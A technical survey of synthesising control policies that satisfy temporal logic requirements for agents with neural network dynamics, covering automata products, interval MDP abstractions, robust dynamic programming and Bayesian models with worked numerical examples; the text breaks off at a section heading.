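# Synthesising policies that satisfy temporal logic requirements for agents containing neural networks

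## What it means to synthesise a policy from a temporal logic requirement

Policy synthesis is the automatic computation of a policy that makes an agent meet a stated requirement. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what has happened so far. The computation starts from a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings, and from the requirement, written in a formal language called temporal logic. It returns a policy with a proof that the requirement holds or, where chance plays a part, with a bound on the probability that it does. Many applications are in robotics and control. A typical requirement is that a delivery robot collects a parcel and then returns to its charger, staying off the stairs the whole time.

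Synthesis grew out of verification, which checks a finished system against a requirement. The best-known verification technique, model checking, explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all of them satisfy the requirement or produces one that does not (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). Synthesis starts without a policy and constructs one that satisfies the requirement by design. For systems that involve chance, checking came before synthesis. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates some of the earliest checking algorithms to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to know whether randomised algorithms worked, and describes a clear recent shift towards computing policies, most visibly in robotics.

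If a check fails, the designer gets a counterexample and has to repair the system. If an exact synthesis procedure fails, no policy for the model satisfies the requirement with probability 0.95, say, and the designer has to change the model or weaken the requirement. Both results hold only for the model used. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes synthesis as producing behaviour that satisfies a specification under a given model, and that qualification matters a great deal when part of the system is a neural network.

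### Models, policies and traces

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (Wells, Kavraki and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP with a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a finite set of actions, some of which are available in each state. The function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and available action, these probabilities sum to 1. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of basic propositions that hold there, such as "goal" or "unsafe".

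As the agent acts, it produces a path, which is an alternating sequence of states and actions. The labels of the states along the path, L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, form its trace. Whether a path satisfies a requirement depends only on its trace, so if two paths pass through different states but have the same trace, either both satisfy the requirement or neither does.

In general, a policy, which many papers call a strategy, maps every finite path to an available action. A memoryless policy is a special case that chooses the action from the current state alone. Fixing a policy removes all choice from the MDP and leaves only randomness, so the agent satisfies any given requirement with a definite probability. The synthesis problem is to find a policy that maximises this probability, and to compute the maximum. Wells and colleagues note that deterministic policies are enough to reach it, so there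 is no need to consider policies that choose between actions at random.

### The language of requirements

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, adds operators about time to "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). An LTL formula is true or false at a given position i in a trace.

- X φ, "next φ", holds at i if φ holds at position i + 1.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i to j − 1.
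- F φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates true U φ: φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬F¬φ: φ holds now and at every later position.

The "until" of LTL is stricter than the English word, because φ U ψ requires ψ to hold eventually. A robot that stays on safe ground forever but never reaches the goal violates ¬unsafe U goal. Researchers call this formula a reach-avoid requirement, and it is common throughout the experimental literature.

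The operators become more useful when nested. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, list the common patterns. GF kitchen means that the robot visits the kitchen infinitely often. FG φ means that φ eventually becomes true and stays true, which suits stability requirements, and G(request ⇒ F response) means that every request is eventually answered. One of their formulas requires an office robot to survey the kitchen periodically, enter the meeting room straight after each kitchen visit, recharge from time to time, stay within wifi range and keep off the epoxy floor.

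No finite stretch of behaviour can confirm or refute GF kitchen. It constrains the infinite future, as LTL formulas can. LTL is part of a larger class, the omega-regular requirements, which are all the requirements on infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. Much practical work avoids reasoning about infinite behaviour by using one of two fragments.

Co-safe LTL restricts which formulas can be written. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which negation applies only to basic propositions and the only temporal operators are "next" and "until", with "eventually" as an abbreviation, so "always" is excluded. Every trace that satisfies a co-safe formula has a good prefix, which is a finite opening stretch after which every possible continuation satisfies the formula. Success can therefore be recognised at a definite moment. "Never enter unsafe ground"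 is not co-safe because it has no good prefix. "Stay safe for the next fifteen steps" is co-safe because it can be written as a finite chain of "next" operators.

LTLf, for "LTL on finite traces", interprets the formulas of LTL over traces that end. At the last position of a trace, X φ is false for every φ. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), which calls the logic widely used in AI, adds a "weak next" operator alongside the ordinary one. Wells and colleagues apply LTLf to MDPs by counting a path as satisfying a formula if at least one of its prefixes does, as though the agent could declare the job finished. Under this convention, G ¬unsafe on its own requires almost nothing, since a robot that starts on safe ground has already satisfied it at the first position. In G ¬unsafe ∧ F goal, the safety condition does constrain the robot, because a single prefix must both contain the goal and avoid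 unsafe ground.

*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) states that LTL is as expressive as first-order logic over infinite traces, and LTLf is as expressive as first-order logic over finite traces. LTLf therefore cannot express a requirement to visit the kitchen infinitely often. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, remark that LTLf is as expressive as LTL, but this is true only in a loose sense. A recent extension, LTLf+, lifts the finite-trace formulas to infinite traces, and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) reports that it has the full expressive power of LTL.

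### From formula to policy

The classical procedure is easiest to follow on a small example. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, describe a robot on a grid that must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must also step on a drying tile before it recharges. Similar tasks appear in later work. In *Sampling-based Reactive Synthesis for Nondeterministic Hybrid Systems* (2023), a robot must dry off on a carpet for ten seconds before it may approach its charger, and Badings and colleagues use such a task as a benchmark for a simulated vehicle.

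A version with seven states is small enough to solve by hand. From the start, the robot crosses a dry track with probability 0.8 or a wet patch with probability 0.2, and either way it arrives at the same junction. There it has two actions. Going straight always reaches the goal. The carpet route leads over the carpet to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in unsafe ground. The robot must reach the goal, avoid unsafe ground and, if it has crossed the wet patch, visit the carpet before the goal. In co-safe LTL:

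(¬unsafe ∧ (¬wet ∨ (¬goal U carpet))) U goal

The first step translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that processes the labels of a trace one position at a time. A deterministic finite automaton is enough for a co-safe or LTLf formula, and software such as the Spot library can build one automatically from a co-safe formula. Four states are enough here. In "clear" the robot has no outstanding visit to make, and in "owing" it still has to visit the carpet. Once the automaton enters "accepted" or "failed", it stays there.

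| Automaton state | on "wet" | on "carpet" | on "goal" | on "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | owing | clear | accepted | failed |
| owing | owing | clear | failed | failed |

A position without labels changes nothing. The automaton enters "accepted" exactly when the trace so far is a good prefix.

The next step is to combine the MDP and the automaton into a product. A product state is a pair (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), then in the product it leads from (s, q) to (s′, δ(q, L(s′))) with the same probability, where δ is the automaton's transition function. Seven MDP states and four automaton states make 28 pairs, of which the robot can reach nine. Importantly, the junction now occurs twice, as (junction, clear) and (junction, owing). Realistic tasks have larger products. In *Control Synthesis from Linear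 Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the task of a nursery robot that looks after a baby, alerts an adult and recharges itself has an automaton with 47 states and a product with 940.

The gain from the construction is that a requirement about whole histories has turned into a plain question of reachability: which policy is most likely to reach an accepted pair? Dynamic programming answers it. Let V(s, q) be the best achievable probability of acceptance from (s, q). Set V to 1 on accepted pairs and to 0 everywhere else, hold failed pairs at 0, and update the remaining pairs repeatedly by

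V(s, q) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′, δ(q, L(s′))),

where the sum runs over all s′. At (junction, clear), going straight is worth 1 and the carpet route 0.9, so the maximum is 1. At (junction, owing), going straight reaches the goal with the carpet still unvisited, which is a failure worth 0, while the carpet route is worth 0.9. After four rounds of updates the value at the start settles at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

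A policy without memory observes only the junction. Always going straight succeeds only when the robot is dry, which has probability 0.8. Always taking the carpet route succeeds with probability 0.9, since even a dry robot then takes an unnecessary risk. Choosing between the two at random gives a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. The best policy without memory therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 and fails five times as often as the best policy with memory.

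That memory is the automaton state q. The optimal policy on the product chooses an action based on (s, q), so a robot that executes it has to keep track of q and update it with each new label. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) states that the optimal policy for such a formula is memoryless on the product and finite-memory on the original MDP, with as many memory modes as the automaton has states. The policy needs no other information about the past, because s determines what can happen next and q determines what must still happen to satisfy the requirement. Some formulas need no memory beyond the current state s. For example, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) shows a robot on a grid whose optimal policy for the reach-avoid formula ¬hazard U goal is memoryless.

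The product adds flags to the state, just as a competent engineer would add a "wet" flag by hand. It derives them mechanically from the formula, so it also works for requirements whose flags would be hard to guess. It keeps only the relevant part of the past, because recording the entire history in the state would make the state space grow exponentially, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call the curse of history.

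Full LTL needs a different kind of automaton, because its traces are infinite and a run cannot stop at an accepting state. The standard choice is a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if some run over it visits accepting states infinitely often. When the model contains no chance, this automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that it can have several possible next states for the same input. Synthesis then amounts to finding a "lasso" in the product, a finite path followed by a cycle through an accepting state. In an MDP, nondeterminism is a problem because the automaton may have to guess what the rest of the trace will contain before the random outcomes that determine it have occurred. Tumova and colleagues explain that the automaton in general has to be deterministic, and that some formulas then require a Rabin automaton, which has a more elaborate acceptance condition and can be doubly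 exponential in the length of the formula. Synthesis then looks for groups of product states in which the agent can remain forever while meeting the acceptance condition, and maximises the probability of reaching one.

This helps explain why the finite fragments are popular. Wells and colleagues tested the advantage by solving LTLf problems on MDPs in two ways. The first method added a terminal state, a "terminate" action and an "alive" proposition to the MDP, translated the formula into ordinary LTL and used standard LTL tools. The second built the finite automaton directly from the LTLf formula. Both methods have the same theoretical complexity, but the second scaled better in their benchmarks.

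### Three places for a neural network

The procedure above assumes that the model is finite and that the designer can list its states and write down each transition probability. It also assumes that, during execution, the agent knows its current state and which labels hold. The finished policy is a table with one action per product state. A neural network can be used at three points in this setup, and each use removes something the procedure needs.

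Engineers who have no usable equations for a vehicle's dynamics may train a neural network on recorded motion and use it as the model. In the systems that Adams and colleagues study, each action has its own trained network f, and the next state is f(x) plus Gaussian noise, where x is the current state. The state is a vector of real numbers, so there are infinitely many states and no table can hold a value for each. The designer can group nearby states into regions, but must then work out where the network sends an entire region. Adams and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable because the function a network computes is not convex. Even an exact answer would describe only the network, which is fitted to data, so a proof about the network is not yet a proof about the vehicle.

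A neural network can do the agent's perceiving. The classical procedure takes the labelling function as given and assumes that the agent observes its own state. A robot with a camera has only an image, from which a network must infer whether the floor is wet. If the network fails to detect the wet patch, the robot arrives at the junction with the wrong memory and goes straight. The partially observable MDP models agents that cannot observe their own state, but Tumova and colleagues describe LTL synthesis for it as especially demanding computationally. The model also assumes a known probability for each observation in each state, and nobody can write such probabilities down for camera images.

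The network can also be the policy itself. This is mostly because a table of optimal actions would be unmanageably large when states are continuous and have many dimensions, while a trained network can cope with them. However, the maximisation step produces a table and does not determine the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights until the agent does well on sampled runs, which proves nothing about the states that the samples missed. Manganaris and colleagues count poor generalisation to unfamiliar conditions and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the known weaknesses of such policies. Training a network to produce plans directly from a formula does not help much either. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) finds this highly efficient but warns that the plans may lack formal safety guarantees. In the wet-patch example, a network whose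 only input is the robot's position is a memoryless policy, so no amount of training will lift it above 0.9 at that junction. To do better, it needs the automaton state, or some substitute for it, as a further input.

The three cases can also occur together. Adams and colleagues mention systems in which engineers train a neural controller in a loop with a neural model, so that one large network describes the whole system's behaviour.

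### Four views of where the assurance should come from

Researchers broadly agree on this diagnosis but disagree on the remedy. Morteza Lahijanian, Luca Laurenti and Alessandro Abate want to restore the finite model. They divide the continuous state space into regions, bound the probabilities of moving between them to get an interval MDP, and run the classical procedure on that. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, report that the probability computed on the finite model is a lower bound on the probability for the continuous model, but that the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Thomas Henzinger and Majid Zamani look instead for a certificate, a function of the state whose expected change from one step to the next proves that the requirement holds.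 Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, acknowledge that certificates now exist even for omega-regular requirements but say they remain hard to find.

Alper Kamil Bozkurt and Miroslav Pajic, who worked on the nursery robot, derive a reward from the automaton and use reinforcement learning to find a policy by trial and error, without needing the transition probabilities. The guarantee then depends on whether learning has converged to the optimum, which is hard to establish when the policy is a neural network. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and Ufuk Topcu, who with others introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, pair an unverified network with a shield, a component that permits only actions from which the agent can still meet a safety requirement. Riccardi and colleagues object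 that such filters guarantee only safety constraints, not richer temporal requirements.

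## Synthesis on a finite abstraction of neural dynamics

Synthesis on a finite abstraction means running the classical procedure on an interval MDP whose states are cells of the continuous state space. Badings and colleagues call this a well-established approach to formal policy synthesis. Their tool builds the probability intervals from samples of a system whose equations are unknown.

Lahijanian, Laurenti and Abate have a strong case for this approach. The abstraction describes only the dynamics, and the formula is added later through its automaton. A designer who has built an abstraction for "reach the depot and avoid the obstacle" can therefore reuse it for "visit both depots" without analysing the network again, as long as the cells line up with the regions in the new formula. The method chooses the policy that does best when every unknown in the abstraction turns out as badly as possible.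 It also proves lower and upper bounds on that policy's probability of success, and the gap between them shows how much precision the approximation loses.

Badings and colleagues planned a simulated drone's flight through turbulence twice, once with an ordinary MDP that used point estimates of the transition probabilities, and once with intervals around those estimates. They then simulated each policy 10,000 times. Under the ordinary MDP's policy, the drone reached its goal much less often than the computed guarantee, while the lower bound computed with the intervals held throughout.

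Supporters also argue that abstraction gives tighter bounds than certificates do. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, describe barrier functions, a common type of safety certificate, as conservative by comparison. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), which is mainly about certificates, acknowledges that abstraction gives sound and automated results and that the user can refine the abstraction when the results are not good enough, but advises using it "only when appropriate".

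### From a network to probability intervals

The fullest account for neural dynamics is still that of Adams and colleagues, whose model has one network f_a for each action and adds zero-mean Gaussian noise v_k to its prediction:

x_{k+1} = f_a(x_k) + v_k.

An action can be a motor command or a choice among existing feedback controllers. In the second case, f_a predicts how the vehicle moves while controller a is running.

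The agent has to satisfy an LTLf formula without leaving a bounded safe set. Finite traces suit this model better than infinite ones because Gaussian noise is unbounded. At every step, the noise has at least some small fixed chance of pushing the agent out of the set, so an agent that runs forever leaves with probability one. A requirement such as "stay inside and visit the kitchen infinitely often" therefore has probability zero under any policy.

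Adams and colleagues divide the safe set into box-shaped cells. Every region in the formula must be an exact union of cells, so that all states in a cell share the same labels. They merge everything outside the safe set into one extra state, which the agent can never leave.

The exact image of a cell under the network is intractable to compute, so Adams and colleagues enclose it in a simpler shape. They use linear relaxation, a technique from research on whether small changes to an input can alter a network's output. It bounds the output of each nonlinear unit between two straight lines, which need to be valid only for the inputs that the unit can receive from that cell. For example, a ReLU unit outputs max(0, t). If t lies between −1 and 2, the line (2/3)(t + 1) is an upper bound that meets the output at both ends of the range, and the constant 0 is a lower bound.

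An algorithm carries these lines through the network layer by layer. To get an upper bound on a weighted sum of units, it uses the upper line of every unit with a positive weight and the lower line of every unit with a negative weight. It ends with two linear functions of the state such that

f̌_a(x) ≤ f_a(x) ≤ f̂_a(x)

in each coordinate, for every x in the cell. The bounds get closer together as the cell shrinks, because each unit then has a narrower range of inputs and the lines fit it better.

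A linear function's values at the corners of a box determine its values throughout the box. Adams and colleagues evaluate both linear bounds at each corner of the cell, which gives one small box per corner, and prove that the convex hull of these boxes contains the image of the entire cell. This is quick because a five-dimensional cell has only 32 corners. CROWN is an algorithm for computing such bounds, and engineers have begun to adopt its descendants. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of them in control.

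The enclosure limits where the network's prediction can lie, and the noise spreads the agent around that prediction. Adams and colleagues rotate and rescale the coordinates so that the noise is independent in each direction with variance 1, and draw the grid in the new coordinates. The probability of landing in a target cell is then a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. This probability is highest when the prediction is at the target's centre and falls as the prediction moves away. The point of the enclosure nearest to the target's centre therefore gives an upper bound on the probability, and the farthest point gives a lower bound.

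Suppose, in one dimension, that the network maps every state in a cell to a prediction between 1.0 and 1.6, that the target cell runs from 1 to 3, and that the noise has variance 1. The prediction nearest the target's centre, 2, is 1.6, from which the agent lands in the target with probability 0.645. The farthest is 1.0, from which the probability is 0.477. The transition probability interval for this pair of cells is therefore [0.477, 0.645].

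Solving an optimisation problem for each pair would be slow, since 15,000 cells and three actions make 675 million combinations. Adams and colleagues save time by replacing the convex hull with the smallest box around it. They can then find the nearest and farthest points one coordinate at a time, and many target cells share the same points. The intervals are wider, though, because the box is larger than the hull. In their experiments, they used the hull only to compute lower bounds for target cells that overlap the enclosure, and found that this balanced precision and speed well.

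The result is an interval MDP with a finite set of cells and a finite set of actions. The probability of moving from cell s to cell s′ under action a has a lower bound P̌(s, a, s′) and an upper bound P̂(s, a, s′). For each s and a, the lower bounds sum over s′ to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so at least one probability distribution fits between them.

### Planning against the worst case

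An interval MDP specifies only ranges for its transition probabilities. Robust dynamic programming plans for the worst case by supposing that, after each choice of action, an adversary picks the permitted distribution that minimises the agent's probability of satisfying the specification.

Suppose that an action can lead to three cells from which the probability of success is 0, 0.5 and 1, and that the intervals for reaching them are [0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.6]. The adversary has to give each cell at least its lower bound, which uses up 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4 to distribute. The most harmful place for it is the cell worth 0, which can take another 0.3 before it reaches its upper bound. The last 0.1 goes to the cell worth 0.5. The distribution is now 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the action is worth

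0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.45.

If the spare probability goes to the best cell first, the distribution is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the value is 0.75. The action is worth between 0.45 and 0.75. If another action were certain to lead to a cell worth 0.5, a robust policy would choose it, even though the original action might be much better.

The full computation repeats this step on the product of the interval MDP with the automaton of the formula:

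V(s, q) = maxₐ min_γ Σ γ(s′) · V(s′, δ(q, L(s′))).

The only change from the classical recursion is the minimum over γ, which ranges over the distributions that the intervals allow for cell s and action a. The adversary finds this minimum by sorting the successor cells by value and assigning each as much probability as the intervals allow, lowest value first. This adds little computation, and the total time is polynomial in the number of states.

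To use the resulting table of actions on the continuous system, the agent finds the cell containing its current state and treats that cell as the state of the finite model.

Adams and colleagues prove that this transfer is sound. Let p̌(s) be the probability of success from cell s when the agent follows the computed policy and the adversary chooses transition distributions to minimise that probability, and let p̂(s) be the probability when the adversary chooses them to maximise it. For every starting state x₀ in s, the probability that the continuous system satisfies the formula lies in [p̌(s), p̂(s)]. This holds because, wherever the agent is inside a cell, its true probabilities of reaching the other cells are among the distributions the adversary could have chosen.

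The upper bound p̂ applies only to the computed policy. If a designer wants a success probability of 0.95 and p̂ is 0.8 at some starting cell, the computed policy falls short there, but another policy might not. The planner chose this policy for its worst-case performance, and a finer abstraction might lead it to choose a different one. To bound what any policy could achieve, the planner has to maximise over actions in the optimistic calculation as well, which is how Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) define their upper bound in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*.

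Requirements on infinite traces need more than reachability on the cells. A transition whose probability interval starts at zero may or may not exist, so it is unclear which groups of cells an agent can remain in forever. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses parity automata and stochastic parity games for this setting. It notes that the abstraction itself can introduce such zeros, because a loose enclosure can overlap cells that the system never enters.

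### Splitting the cells that matter

A coarse grid gives wide intervals, but a fine one takes too long to build. Adams and colleagues therefore start with a coarse grid, then repeatedly synthesise a policy and split a fixed number of cells. In the one-dimensional example above, suppose that halving the cell also halves the range of predictions, to between 1.0 and 1.3 for one half and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the other. The interval [0.477, 0.645] then becomes [0.477, 0.573] for one half and [0.573, 0.645] for the other.

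To choose the cells, they give each one a score:

θ(s) = (p̂(s) − p̌(s)) · Σₐ Σ_{s′} (P̂(s′, a, s) − P̌(s′, a, s)).

The first factor is the gap between the two bounds on success from cell s. The paper prints this factor with its sign reversed, which would rank the cells that least need splitting highest. The sum measures how uncertain the transitions into s are, over all actions and all cells the agent could come from. A cell scores highly when both its value and how often the agent arrives there are uncertain, because such a cell passes the most uncertainty on to the others.

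Adams and colleagues split each selected cell in two along one dimension. To shrink the enclosures of the network's output as much as possible, they check how much the linear bounds stretch each edge of the cell and cut across the edge that stretches most.

The researchers tested the method on three systems from the literature, using networks they trained on data from each system. The computations ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

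| System | Actions | Network for each action | Final number of cells | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 3 dimensions | 7 | 4 hidden layers of 50 neurons | about 10,000 | about 36 minutes |
| Nonlinear system, 2 dimensions | 4 | 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 1,500 | about 65 seconds |
| Nonlinear system, 5 dimensions | 3 | 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | about 15,000 | about 2 hours |

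The car had to overtake a stationary obstacle and reach a region beyond it. Its state was its position and orientation, and each action steered it towards a different heading. Refinement left most of the grid coarse and concentrated on critical places such as the corners of the obstacle. The final abstraction had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at its finest resolution. Adams and colleagues coloured a cell green if the lower bound on success was at least 0.95, red if the upper bound was below 0.95, and orange otherwise. Some red cells turned green during refinement, which is possible only because the upper bound applies to the current policy.

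In two dimensions the agent had a richer task than reach-avoid: it had to visit two destinations, in either order, while avoiding an obstacle. The whole process took about a minute. The task for the five-dimensional system was reach-avoid again, and the process took 2 hours, 1.5 of which were spent building the interval MDPs. For much of the state space, the bounds showed that the policy almost always or almost never succeeds.

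These guarantees are informative for networks with hundreds of neurons, which is more than earlier work on neural dynamic models had managed for such requirements. But a uniform grid of 15,000 cells in five dimensions would have fewer than seven divisions per dimension, so the result depends heavily on refinement putting the cells in the right places. Ten Voorde (2024), in *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, applied the framework to a cart balancing a pendulum, partly to test whether its guarantees carry over from the network to the underlying system, and concluded that they are relevant to it.

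### Tighter models than intervals

Much of the later work has been on the intervals, because they discard information that the designer already has. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) shows this with an example that has six cells, numbered 1 to 6, and splits the range of the noise into five equally likely parts. From cell 1, noise in part 1 takes the agent to cell 1 or 2, noise in part 2 takes it to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to part 5, which takes it to cell 5 or 6.

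No part of the noise is certain to lead to any particular cell, so every interval has lower bound 0. The upper bound is 1/5 for cells 1 and 6, which only one part can reach, and 2/5 for the others. These intervals allow a distribution that gives cells 5 and 6 no probability. The real system cannot produce this distribution, because part 5 has probability 1/5 and always leads to cell 5 or 6. The adversary can still choose it, so the planner has to guard against it.

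As an alternative, Gracia and Lahijanian use a set-valued MDP. For each part of the noise, it stores the part's exact probability and the set of cells the part can lead to, and the adversary may choose only within that set. The worst case is then easy to compute by multiplying the lowest value in each set by the probability of its part and adding the results. If the six cells have values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the value at cell 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 with sets, compared with between 0.24 and 0.76 with intervals, for the same cells and the same division of the noise.

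Gracia and Lahijanian prove that sets never give looser bounds than intervals in this construction. For a three-dimensional unicycle with about 27,000 cells, using sets raised the average lower bound on the probability of success from 0.479 to 0.707, but synthesis took 24 minutes instead of 7, and memory use rose from 0.55 to 0.96 GB. On a two-dimensional unicycle with a fine grid, sets were also faster, taking 4.5 minutes instead of 17. In simulation, the three-dimensional unicycle succeeded about nine times in ten under either policy, so even the better bound was well below the actual success rate. None of these benchmarks had neural dynamics, but the construction needs only an enclosure of the states reachable from each cell, which linear relaxation provides for a network.

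The choice of model also affects whether refinement eventually works. Adams and colleagues state that the gap between their bounds shrinks monotonically as the cells shrink, and that the policy is therefore optimal for an infinitely fine grid. Gracia and Lahijanian's results for abstractions in general cast doubt on the claim of monotonic shrinking, because finer grids do not always improve the bounds and sometimes make them worse. For example, splitting a target cell replaces one interval with two, and the adversary may then hold both halves at their lower bounds at once, even though no single starting state would do so.

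For interval MDPs built from enclosures, as in the six-cell example, Gracia and Lahijanian prove that refinement can fail to tighten the guarantee at all. If the dynamics stretch distances, the image of a cell is larger than a cell at any resolution, so it never fits inside one, and the lower bounds stay at zero however fine the uniform grid becomes. In their counterexample, the guarantee never improves on "between 0 and 1". Set-valued MDPs do converge under assumptions that include a bounded disturbance and a bounded transition density. On a temperature-control benchmark, eight rounds of refinement brought the gap below 2 per cent with sets but did not narrow it with intervals. Results were similar for a simulated cart on a version of the wet-patch task.

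This negative result probably does not apply to Adams and colleagues' setting. They compute intervals from the Gaussian density instead of counting which enclosures fit inside which cells, and Gracia and Lahijanian include abstractions with the tightest possible intervals under additive Gaussian noise among those that converge. Linear relaxation makes the intervals somewhat looser, but the looseness disappears as the cells shrink. Optimality in the limit is therefore plausible for neural dynamics with Gaussian noise. This reasoning would not extend to a network whose noise enters differently, for example as one of its inputs.

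Mathiesen and colleagues made the most direct improvement to the treatment of neural dynamics. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, the probability of landing in a target cell is a product with one factor per coordinate. Adams and colleagues bound these factors and multiply the bounds to get a single interval for each target cell, whereas Mathiesen and colleagues store the bounds on the individual factors. On a grid of four rows and five columns, each pair of cell and action then needs 4 + 5 = 9 intervals instead of 20, and the reduction grows with the number of dimensions.

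The bounds also become tighter, because the adversary must choose one distribution over rows and one over columns instead of setting each cell's probability separately. This makes the inner minimisation harder, so Mathiesen and colleagues approximate it with a series of linear programs. Their benchmarks include neural network dynamic models. On systems with six and seven dimensions, existing tools returned trivial bounds, while the new method found policies with a guaranteed success probability above 0.95.

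Changing the network can also give tighter bounds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that tools such as CROWN can handle large networks but mainly check them after training. If the check fails, engineers must retrain the network and check it again. The paper makes the computation of reachable sets differentiable, so that training can penalise a network whose reachable sets are too large. It uses these sets for planning during operation, not for synthesis from temporal logic. A network trained this way should still be easier to abstract, because smaller enclosures give narrower intervals.

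### When the weights themselves are uncertain

Adams and colleagues fix the weights of each network at their most likely values. With few data, many other weights would fit almost as well, and a policy that is safe for one set of weights may be unsafe for another. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, that reflects how well each choice fits the data. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) extends synthesis to dynamics modelled by these networks, for reach-avoid requirements with a limit of N steps.

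Their method also divides the state space into cells, but does not build an interval MDP. It works backwards from the final step and computes for each cell a lower bound K on the probability of reaching the goal safely in the remaining time. At the final step, K is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. For each earlier step, the algorithm treats each cell and candidate action as follows.

1. It sets a threshold v, normally the highest value of K at the next step among the neighbouring cells.
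2. It draws a set of weights from the posterior and widens it into a small box of similar weights.
3. It propagates the whole cell and the whole box of weights through the network, which gives a region that contains every possible prediction, and enlarges this region to allow for noise.
4. It accepts the box of weights if every cell that the region touches has a value of at least v.
5. After many draws, it adds up the posterior probability of the accepted boxes, without counting overlaps twice, and multiplies the total by v and by the probability that the noise stays within the allowance.

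The product is a valid lower bound for that cell and action. Choosing the action with the highest bound at each step gives what Wicker and colleagues call a maximally certified policy. This policy maximises the bound rather than the true probability of success, so they do not claim it is optimal.

In the experiments, a point mass with a four-dimensional state had to get around obstacles, and the algorithm tried 100 candidate actions in each cell. On the hardest benchmark, synthesised policies had more than four times as many certified states as policies learned purely from data, and their average guaranteed probability was more than three times as high. These ratios compare only provable safety, so a learned policy with a low bound may work well but be hard to certify.

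The bounds are conservative, partly because Wicker and colleagues account for only 99 per cent of the noise in each coordinate and count everything beyond that as failure. With four coordinates, this lowers the bound by about 4 per cent at every step. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal, its bound cannot exceed 0.67, however good the policy is. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to the environments that researchers use to test state-of-the-art reinforcement learning.

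The model draws new weights from the posterior at every step, which can make a policy look safer than it is. This common convention makes the backward computation possible because the next state then depends only on the current state and action. A real vehicle's dynamics, though unknown to the designer, stay the same from step to step. Suppose the data make it equally likely that the vehicle drifts one unit to the left at every step or one unit to the right at every step. Over 100 steps the real vehicle drifts 100 units, but in the model the drifts mostly cancel out and the vehicle typically ends up about 10 units off course. A policy that tolerates a drift of 30 units would therefore look safe in the model but fail every time on the real vehicle.

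## Building the abstraction from samples when the dynamics are unknown

Linear relaxation needs the network's weights, but a supplier may provide only a compiled simulator. Even with the weights, the network may be too large for the relaxation to give useful bounds. In either case, the designer can still run the simulator from chosen states and record the states it reaches. Data-driven abstraction builds the interval MDP from these records.

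DARSY, the tool by Badings and colleagues, needs only a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the dynamics vary with the state, and a simulator that the user can reset to any state. The simulator can be a neural network, although all ten systems in the published tests have conventional equations.

A number L is a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics f if, for any two states x₁ and x₂, any action u and any noise value η,

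|f(x₁, u, η) − f(x₂, u, η)| ≤ L · |x₁ − x₂|.

Both terms of the inequality use the same noise value, so it compares two vehicles that start slightly apart and meet the same gust of wind. After one step, the distance between them is at most L times what it was before. Without some assumption of this kind, a finite number of samples would prove nothing about the states between the sampled ones.

### From samples to probability intervals

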